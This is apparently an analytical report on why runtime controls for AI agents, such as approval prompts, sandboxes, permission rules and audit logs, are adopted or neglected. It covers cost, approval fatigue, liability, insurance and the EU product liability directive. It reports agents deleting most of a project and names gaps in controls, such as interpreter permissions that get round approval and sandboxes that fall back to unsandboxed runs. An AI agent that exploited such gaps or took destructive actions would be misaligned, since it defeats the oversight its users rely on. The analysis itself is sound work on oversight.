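| Automated reviewer | 30 | 1.5 seconds | 45 seconds | 3.5% |
| Person | 30 | 20 seconds | 600 seconds | 46% |

The total delay depends much more on how many calls are sent for review than on how fast the rule runs. At Aegis's median delay, checking 200 calls against the rule would take 1.7 seconds. Reviewing all 200 would take five minutes with the automated reviewer and more than an hour with a person. The assumed 1.5 seconds per automated review is rather slow for a model. At the speeds in *Authenticated Workflows*, 30 reviews would take between 4.5 and 15 seconds.

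The 20-second figure, however, depends on someone watching the screen. Aegis checks for an answer every two seconds, which alone could add up to a minute over 30 approvals. If nobody answered any of the requests, the waits could total two and a half hours.

### Do the cheapest controls spread furthest?

Some adoption patterns fit the view that controls take too much time and money to run. Makers offer approval prompts mostly where a person can answer quickly, and many companies have dropped some human approvals. Controls for stopping an agent are the best documented, and they take almost no time or money to run until someone uses them.

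Anthropic also reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who don't. Fewer interruptions could explain the difference, but the people who turned on auto mode may already have been heavier users, so the figure probably overstates the effect of removing the prompts.

This view explains the use of audit logs much less well. A container can take seconds to start, while a structured record takes a fraction of a millisecond to write, yet Wei found more projects with sandboxes than with structured records. Rule checks take under a millisecond, and they were also less common in the EMA survey than that speed would suggest.

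Developers may avoid these controls because most of the cost is in staff time, which the benchmarks leave out because they time only the software. A less likely explanation is that developers believe the controls are slower than they are. In that case, the benchmarks should persuade them, and adoption should rise without any change in the technology.

### The work of setting up and maintaining controls

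Someone has to decide what the agent may do, even though these tools look easy to install. Aegis needs two lines of code, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a single installation command and a few lines of configuration. But if nobody has loaded any rules into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action by default, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed".

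People also have to spend time correcting rules. Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 tool calls, and it made the expected decision on 13. In the other case, it blocked a command to delete one temporary folder instead of asking the user for approval, because the beginning of the command matched a rule against deleting the entire disk. The check took 0.35 ms, but a person would need much longer to rewrite the rule.

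Aegis also raised false alarms, flagging six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding exceptions for particular tools. At the same rate, a task with 200 harmless calls would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms. If a person needed 20 seconds to clear each one, clearing them would take about 48 seconds, nearly thirty times as long as all the automatic checks.

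This upkeep grows with the number of users and tools. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Garner's platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, describes how tedious it was to keep updating lists of approved commands by hand. The account promotes the product that replaced those lists, but the complaint is plausible. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

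The delay Aegis adds to about 3.5 million tool calls totals eight hours, or one engineer's working day. An hour of an engineer's time also costs much more than an hour of an agent's waiting, so upkeep is probably by far the larger expense for most deployers.

Good audit logs need more of this work than most controls. The facts that explain a refund, from the employee's approval to the payment company's confirmation, are often in different systems, and someone has to connect them. Microsoft's toolkit records what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded in the outside world. Detailed logs can also conflict with privacy laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible. Nian and colleagues recommend recording selectively and redacting sensitive details, so someone must decide what to leave out without losing the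 evidence an investigator would need.

The time and money needed to run controls could explain why containers are more common than audit logs. A developer can take a standard container from existing tools, but has to fit an audit log to the business. However, "too much work" can explain the absence of almost any control, and neither Aegis's benchmark nor Microsoft's measures staff hours. Microsoft offers the simpler explanation that people tend not to adopt optional security, which would apply even to a control that took no effort to maintain.

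A new standard may help separate these explanations. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, which is meant to let developers use the same runtime controls across different frameworks. If integration work is the main obstacle, developers who can reuse controls should adopt more of them. If adoption stays low, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of demand or the default settings.

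### Voice, trading and high-volume services

A 1.5-second delay is trivial in a 20-minute programming task, but someone talking to a voice agent would notice it before every answer. They would not notice an 8 ms delay. A reply on a LangChain developers' forum, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, recommends running the safety check alongside the answer when the first words must arrive quickly. It warns that unsafe text may reach the user before the check finishes, and advises developers who cannot accept this to run the check first.

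Trading and machine control can have much tighter time limits. Microsoft cautions that its full toolkit may be too slow for control loops that must finish in under 10 ms. But an agent that consults a language model before each action usually takes at least hundreds of milliseconds, so it would miss that deadline even without safety controls. The objection is stronger when a model sets a strategy and conventional software carries it out at high speed. In that case, a trading firm could review the model's plan before trading starts and build fixed spending limits into the fast software.

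High volume is less of a problem for rules and logs than for review. Microsoft's benchmark processed about 11,000 fully checked actions per second, or nearly a billion a day, again without disk or network. A company that sent a million calls a day to an automated reviewer taking 1.5 seconds per call would need about 17 reviews running at all times, and the tokens would add to the cost. Human review at 20 seconds per call would need roughly 700 people working eight-hour days. Such a company has a good reason not to review every call, but running cost is a weak reason to go without rules and logs.

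## The view that approval requests ask too much of developers

A company can pay for all the time its staff spend approving an agent's actions and still get little protection, because people may click "yes" without reading. On this view, attention is scarcer than time or money. A programmer probably won't check the two-hundredth command as carefully as the first, while a permission rule checks every command the same way.

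*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks Claude Code to rework a program's login system. That one request can produce dozens of approval prompts for file changes, shell commands and calls to outside services. Each prompt interrupts whatever else the programmer is doing. Most of the actions are harmless, so the prompts soon stop working as warnings. Once the programmer stops reading them, they still interrupt but no longer protect, so it makes sense to turn them off. A programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

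Even a programmer who reads all the prompts may not learn much from them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

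If attention is the main constraint, we would expect people to gradually abandon controls that prompt them for approval and keep controls that confine the agent silently. Even careful people would start approving requests without reading them, and experienced users would do so more than beginners. People would also turn off a sandbox if it kept interrupting them.

### What Claude Code users do with prompts

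In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual approval.

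The 62% is hard to interpret because it combines very different choices. A user who once told Claude Code to stop asking before it runs tests counts the same as a user who never sees a prompt. The 25% is better evidence that people are abandoning prompts, but it is a share of sessions, so heavy users have more influence on it. Some of those sessions may run inside a container, where going without prompts is less risky.

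Users have also been writing very broad permission rules. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter, such as Python. Allowing interpreters is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because an interpreter runs any code the agent writes. An agent that needs approval to delete a folder with the usual command can write a Python script to delete it instead.

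Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Even in the second case, about 24% of users have a rule this broad. Anthropic says the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that more experienced users more often let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

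Fatigue could explain this increase, but so could the default setting or differences between users. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people who never wanted prompts still had to find the setting that removes them. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

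Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also suggest that watching is a weak substitute for approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so they seem to have been steering the work more than preventing damage. Interrupting is also too late to save a folder if the user only notices the problem after it has been deleted.

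### What developers say about their own approvals

Two groups of academic researchers asked developers about their habits. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited participants mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and removed the rest as incomplete, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

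Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A gap that small could easily be chance. One reason careful reviewers did little better may be that the two tasks require different skills. A reviewer can see which lines have changed, but a person answering an approval prompt has to predict what a command will do.

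The 61% would include a developer who approves every web search but studies every deletion, so it does not mean that most careful developers are reckless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving familiar, low-risk actions without a close look can be reasonable. They did not ask whether developers had approved some commands in advance through permission rules.

Wu and colleagues' other results are harder to explain as sensible shortcuts. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review their actions less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with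 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

So ignorance of the danger is not the main problem. Fatigue may be, but this is less certain because Wu and colleagues did not measure how many approval requests each developer received. They propose testing whether scrutiny falls as the number of requests rises. Removing every request would still leave the three tasks that developers most often found very demanding, which were understanding code they had not written (59%), tracking changes across files and sessions (58%) and dealing with doubt about whether the work was correct (57%).

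Salerno and colleagues found more varied habits. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time, but 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, preferring to be asked each time.

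Many people in this survey seem to ration their attention. About 77% looked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This works well if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it would not help much with the harmless-looking setup script in Zhong and colleagues' example. People can also skip these checks when facing a deadline. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything.

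Both studies rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Neither used a representative sample. Salerno and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose users receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and approve 97% of them. The 30 they reject could include all 10 dangerous requests, or they could all be harmless commands that the users didn't want. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch.

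There is still some reason to worry about the 97% approval rate. Users click "don't ask again" to stop requests they consider routine, and users in bypass mode, who would presumably approve nearly everything, see no prompts. The remaining prompts should therefore include a larger share of requests worth refusing, and the people answering them should be more inclined to refuse.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that people are willing to say no when they have something meaningful to judge. But we can't infer from this how many permission prompts they should reject. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, whereas they usually have little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

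Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which requests people should refuse. Most of the 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a planted dangerous command, and testers did worse after seeing many prompts. A smaller experiment had more encouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

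One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action by the agent. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. They also distinguished between minor and serious overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Prompts can evidently work when they are few and describe the action in plain language. However, sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, too short to show what happens to someone who answers prompts all day.

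Another group of 35 people could set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, although "allow" would have avoided the interruptions. This is some evidence against the view that people want to get rid of prompts, at least before they have dealt with them for a while.

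The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people did not examine the remaining ones more carefully. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. This suggests that the number of prompts is not all that matters. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they were already protected. However, Yan added some people to the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

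The content of a prompt may therefore matter as much as its frequency. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that shows what the next action would cause when combined with earlier ones. People who used it decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than people who received the same evidence as a log, though the study was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. For the retailer's forty refunds, a screen like this could display a warning that the customer had asked for one refund and the agent was about to issue a second.

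### How a sandbox removes prompts

The other way to save developers' attention is to request approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Wang and colleagues and the software vendor TrueFoundry.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how the operating system limits what shell commands can do, however the commands are written. By default, they can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet domains. In "auto-allow" mode, a command that stays within these limits runs without a prompt, while one that needs more access goes through the usual approval process. Claude Code still asks before a command deletes the user's home folder, and rules that forbid an action still apply.

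The programmer no longer has to work out whether each command is safe, because the limits apply to every command. If a Python script with a harmless-looking name tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the computer, the operating system stops it.

The 84% figure measures how often Claude Code interrupted people, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. A sandbox with no limits would eliminate every prompt. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so they may be able to read private keys unless the user blocks access. Anthropic also warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com may allow stolen data to be sent out.

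The sandbox also takes work to set up. It works immediately on a Mac, but Linux users must install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu need an additional security profile. Programs that save files outside the project need permission for specific folders. Each internet domain triggers a prompt the first time a program needs it. Docker, a common tool for running containers, does not work inside the sandbox, so users must run it outside. Anthropic's engineers are probably better than most at solving these problems, so other companies may not achieve the same 84%.

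Users can also believe they have a sandbox when they do not. If a required package is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. A company that wants Claude Code to refuse instead has to change a setting.

A sandbox that doesn't suit the work can bring back approval prompts. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was too strict for legitimate work, too loose to prevent harm, or both. Some sandboxes blocked tests, stopped programmers from building their projects or cut off access to graphics processors. The agent's software then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough offers, people turned the sandbox off. People have turned off other restrictions too. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted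 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that tries to avoid this problem by making mistakes reversible. It holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, and users had to respond less often. In another 11 tasks, commands had hidden destructive effects, and the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. The user could still reject the changes in the other three. The approach suits programmers well, but it covers only files, so the retailer could not use it to take back a refund that had reached a customer's bank account.

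### Do people keep the controls that don't interrupt them?

Many makers still offer approval prompts. Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 could ask for approval while the agent worked. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, for instance by restricting its folders, tools or network access.

Makers also do not always turn on the controls that work without interrupting the user. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding tools and found that only Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, and both could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot left the user to turn the sandbox on, and OpenCode had no sandbox. If makers mainly wanted to interrupt users less, more of them would probably have made the sandbox the default. The setup work may have discouraged them, since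 a sandbox that breaks a new customer's first project makes a bad first impression.

Approval is still the most common of the safeguards that Wu and colleagues asked developers about. They found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what agents could access, and only 20% logged or audited agents' actions. Logging doesn't interrupt anyone, so it should be much more popular if developers chose controls mainly to avoid interruptions.

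Reading a log later does take attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Limited attention could therefore explain why people don't read logs, but it is a poor explanation for not keeping them, since an unread log can still help after something goes wrong. In the same survey, 58% of respondents asked for audit logs or some other lasting record.

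Limited attention explains how people use approval prompts much better than it explains which controls they have. A developer can truthfully report that an agent needs approval for risky actions and still approve most requests without reading them. That developer would give the same survey answer as one who checks every command.

The explanation is also mostly about programmers, who sit at a screen while the agent works. Six of the enterprise products in Staufer and colleagues' index can run with nobody present, so there is no user to tire with approval requests. Most of the sandboxes in the index belong to developer tools and browser agents, although by this reasoning the makers of those six products should rely heavily on them.

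## The view that liability and insurance decide adoption

On this view, companies pay for controls when they or their insurers would have to pay for the damage, and neglect them when someone else would bear the loss. If an employee approves forty mistaken refunds without looking, the retailer loses $2,340 and the employee loses nothing. An employer facing a large enough bill will insist on approval prompts even if its programmers are tired of them.

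Legal scholars made this argument about accidents before AI agents existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law to agents, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. When several parties could each help prevent an accident, any party that would pay nothing for the harm has too little reason to try. *How to Count AIs* (2026) draws on Alan Sykes's similar 1984 argument that employers take better precautions when they must pay for their employees' wrongs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Sharkey, Gordon-Tapiero and other scholars who expect developers to design safer products if courts hold them liable for defects or take away their unjust profits.

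If this view is right, makers will leave controls optional when contracts pass the losses to customers, and deployers with the most to lose will use the most controls. It is less clear what the view implies for audit logs, because a log can help either side in court.

### Negligence and product liability

Suppose a property company uses an agent to manage the heating in its buildings. During a freeze, the agent turns off the heating in one building to save energy, and the pipes burst and flood the tenants' flats. A permission rule that refused any setting below 10°C would have prevented the damage.

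The tenants could sue the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For an agent, the precaution might be a guardrail or human oversight. The less a control costs, the harder it is to defend leaving it out. A temperature rule takes perhaps an afternoon to write and a fraction of a second to check, so the company would struggle to argue that it was too burdensome.

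*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) rejects a defence the company might raise, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It argues that after so many published incidents, deployers ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible harm. *How to Count AIs* predicts that agents will pursue goals in ways people cannot foresee, and concludes that holding people liable will not be enough. The first argument is more convincing for the burst pipes, because the company could have set a minimum temperature without knowing why an agent might turn off the heating.

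Product liability concerns defects in the product more than anyone's carelessness. *Operational Agency* describes an American test of whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The tenants could argue that the agent should have come with a preset minimum temperature. The maker could reply that the property company chose the settings. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under these rules.

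*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more specific test, the "Reasonable Agent" standard. A court would ask whether the developer had included particular features, such as confirmation before important actions and tamper-evident records of tool calls and approvals. Judges and juries could check for these without expertise in machine learning. But a court might give a company credit for prompts that nobody reads. *Acting with AI* recognises part of this problem, noting that a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting on its own for a long time.

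### Who carries the risk under the platforms' terms

Contracts determine much of how liability is divided between maker and deployer. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with a version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* that covers the ChatGPT Team plan and may have changed since.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where a person should review the output? | Customer | Customer |
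| Who is responsible for activity on the account? | Customer | Customer |
| Which outside claims against the customer does the maker cover? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| What is the most the maker pays for other losses? | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Does the maker promise that the service matches its documentation? | No | Yes, in all material respects |

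Anthropic's cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits, revenue and data, which would make up much of a business's losses when an agent goes wrong.

OpenAI's promise that its software will work as documented gives a customer some protection if a control fails. If the documentation says that a tool waits for approval and the software runs it without approval, the customer could claim for breach of contract, up to the liability cap. The promise does not help a customer who never turned approval on.

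Customers also agreed to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that relate to the customers' applications. If the tenants sued OpenAI over a heating agent that the property company had built with OpenAI's models, the property company might have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

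Individuals also bear risk. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users are responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT solely responsible for the actions and settings they enable. The bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

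### What a control is worth to each party

Suppose the property company faces a 4% chance each year of a flood that would cause $2 million in damage. A control costing $40,000 a year, mostly in staff time, would cut the chance to 1%. The average yearly loss would fall from $80,000 to $20,000, so the control would be worth buying because it would save $60,000 a year, more than it costs.

Whether anyone buys the control depends on who would pay for the flood. If the property company pays the maker $100,000 a year in fees, a cap of 12 months' fees limits the maker's share to 5% of the loss. The control would save the maker only $3,000 a year, so the maker would decline to buy it. The property company bears the other 95% and would save $57,000 a year, so it should buy the control. If they split the loss equally, each would save $30,000 and neither would buy the control alone, even though buying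 it would leave them $20,000 better off together.

The property company also has to judge the risk correctly. If it believed that the control would cut the chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, it would expect to save only $28,500 and would decide against the control. This kind of mistake is plausible, because many of EMA's respondents were confident about their agents' access without following least privilege.

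Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further, because a company with $500,000 in assets can't lose much more than that, however large the flood. The control would save it about $15,000 a year, and the tenants would bear the rest of the risk.

The calculation changes if the maker can build the control once and supply it to every customer. With fourteen customers like the property company, the maker would save $42,000 a year, enough to justify a shared control costing $40,000. The maker could also charge for the control. Low liability therefore explains why a maker would leave a control switched off better than it explains why a maker would never build one, because an optional control still helps to sell the product.

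### Why an audit log can help or hurt

After the flood, the heating agent's log might help the maker by showing that a manager at the property company had read a clear warning and approved the shutdown. It might instead help the tenants by showing that the agent had ignored a minimum temperature. If it also showed that the maker's engineers had seen the same fault in ten other buildings and done nothing, negligence would be much easier to prove.

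A company deciding whether to keep a log doesn't know whether the records will help or hurt it in a dispute. If it expects its agents to behave well and its staff to follow the rules, the log is cheap protection. If it doubts either, it may prefer not to keep one, especially if the other side would have to prove its case without those records. Choosing not to keep a log can therefore be rational even when logging costs almost nothing, which the running-cost explanation could not account for.

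The same reasoning applies to alerts, because a company that ignores a warning can look worse in court than one that never had a warning system. But going without logs and alerts is a poor strategy for a company that bears most of its own losses, because it needs the log to find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, as a product. It does not cover free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

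In the Council of the European Union's text, the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. A company selling an agent under its own brand could therefore be liable even if another company made the model. If the model is a defective component, its maker can be liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company.

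Several provisions would make it harder for the maker of an agent to blame the user or the unpredictability of AI:

- Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use can include mistakes that people make when they are not concentrating. A maker that relies on approval prompts could have trouble arguing that it expected users to read all of them.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
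- A third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If an attacker planted an instruction that made a defective heating agent turn itself off, the tenants could still claim in full.
- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take any failure to do so into account. This could matter to companies that sell agent firewalls or automated reviewers.

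The maker also can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so the 12-month cap would not apply to the tenants. But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Purely financial losses do not qualify, and only people, not companies, can claim compensation for their own damage. The retailer therefore could not use the directive to recover its forty refunds, and a programmer whose agent deleted a work project could not use it to claim for the lost data.

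Suppose $400,000 of the property company's $2 million flood damage is to tenants' belongings and the rest is to the company's buildings. If the tenants claimed from the maker, the maker's exposure would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, and the control would save it $15,000 a year instead of $3,000. That is still less than the control costs for one customer, but three customers, instead of fourteen, would be enough to justify a shared control. The maker might try to recover the $400,000 from the property company through a clause like OpenAI's, because the directive's ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person.

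### How the directive treats missing evidence

The directive also changes the maker's incentives to keep logs. If the tenants present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it has. A court can limit this disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't disclose what it must, the court presumes the product was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise.

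Hiding a damaging log therefore becomes riskier, but a maker that never kept one may be able to say that it has nothing to disclose, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Even then, courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. They must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenants show that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions, but without a log it would have no record of what its agent did.

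Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the damage that occurred. Missing logs could lead to this presumption if a court treated the logging duties in the EU AI Act as such a rule.

These provisions put pressure mainly on manufacturers. A property company that only uses someone else's agent is not a manufacturer, so a negligence claim against it would follow ordinary national rules on evidence. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

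National laws also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, last updated August 2026) tracks them. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft lets courts decide how a company presents existing evidence, but they cannot make it create new material or fine it for refusing. If an agent's records were in five systems, tenants in Denmark might get a single timeline, while tenants in Finland might get five files and have to piece the events together themselves.

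Finland's draft also omits a defence that most of the other countries in the article have kept. The defence frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It could help the maker of an agent that fails in a new way, but it would be hard to use if researchers had already published a description of the failure.

Member states must have their laws in force by 9 December 2026. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August, according to Freeman and colleagues. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it applies from 9 December (*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive doesn't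 apply directly, so people there will probably have to rely on the old rules until Austria passes a law.

Even in countries that meet the deadline, the old directive will still cover products placed on the market before that date. The date a product first reached the market is easy to establish for a kettle, but may be harder for a cloud-based agent that its maker changes every few weeks.

### What courts have decided

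Court rulings have given companies little guidance so far. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites two 2024 rulings on responsibility for automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company whose software screened job applicants had acted as the employer's agent, in the legal sense of acting on the employer's behalf.

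The Air Canada ruling supports the idea that deployers are responsible for their systems. The Workday ruling suggests that suppliers may be responsible too, though it did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and Workday's software assessed applicants, so neither case shows how a court would treat an agent that deleted files or paid the wrong people. *Agents of Chaos* notes that courts have no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

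Disputes between makers and deployers may produce few public rulings, because both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms send most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private. A deployer that lost money because an approval prompt failed could win its case without other deployers learning that the prompt was unreliable. The EU directive should make claims by injured people more visible, because member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts.

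### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance can weaken the incentive to buy controls. If the property company's policy paid for everything above the first $100,000 of its $1.9 million share of the flood loss, the control would save the company $3,000 a year and the insurer $54,000. The company would have no reason to spend $40,000 on the control unless the insurer required it or cut the premium by at least $37,000.

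So far, many insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to Fenwick, a law firm. Insurers can choose whether to add it to commercial general liability policies, which typically cover claims that a business injured someone or damaged their property. Carrier Management (2026) reported that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's AI exclusions. Some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever AI is involved, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

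It is not yet clear how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expected insurers to rapidly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most types of insurance, but that they were still deciding what to do. Other policies may still pay. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) explains that cyber insurance could cover some privacy losses, and that cyber or property insurance could cover some business interruptions caused by AI.

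An exclusion might encourage adoption more than a generous policy would. If the property company's insurer refused to cover AI, the company would bear its whole $1.9 million share again and save $57,000 by buying the control. But an exclusion applies however careful a company is, so it doesn't reward the company for having controls or specify which ones to buy.

### Dedicated cover and AIUC-1

A few companies want insurance to play a larger role in agent safety. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, created AIUC-1, a standard that companies can follow to get their agents certified. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist argued that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already walking back their voluntary commitments. He thinks insurance gives agent makers a financial reason to improve safety. He compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security certificate that helped start-ups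 win large customers' trust.

AIUC-1 covers several of the runtime controls that agents often lack. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists audit trails, logging and human oversight under accountability, and fail-safes under safety. The standards body BSI audits companies' operational controls for the certificate, which also involves adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave). A certified company should therefore have more than a written policy, but the certificate does not guarantee that anyone will read the logs or press the stop button in time.

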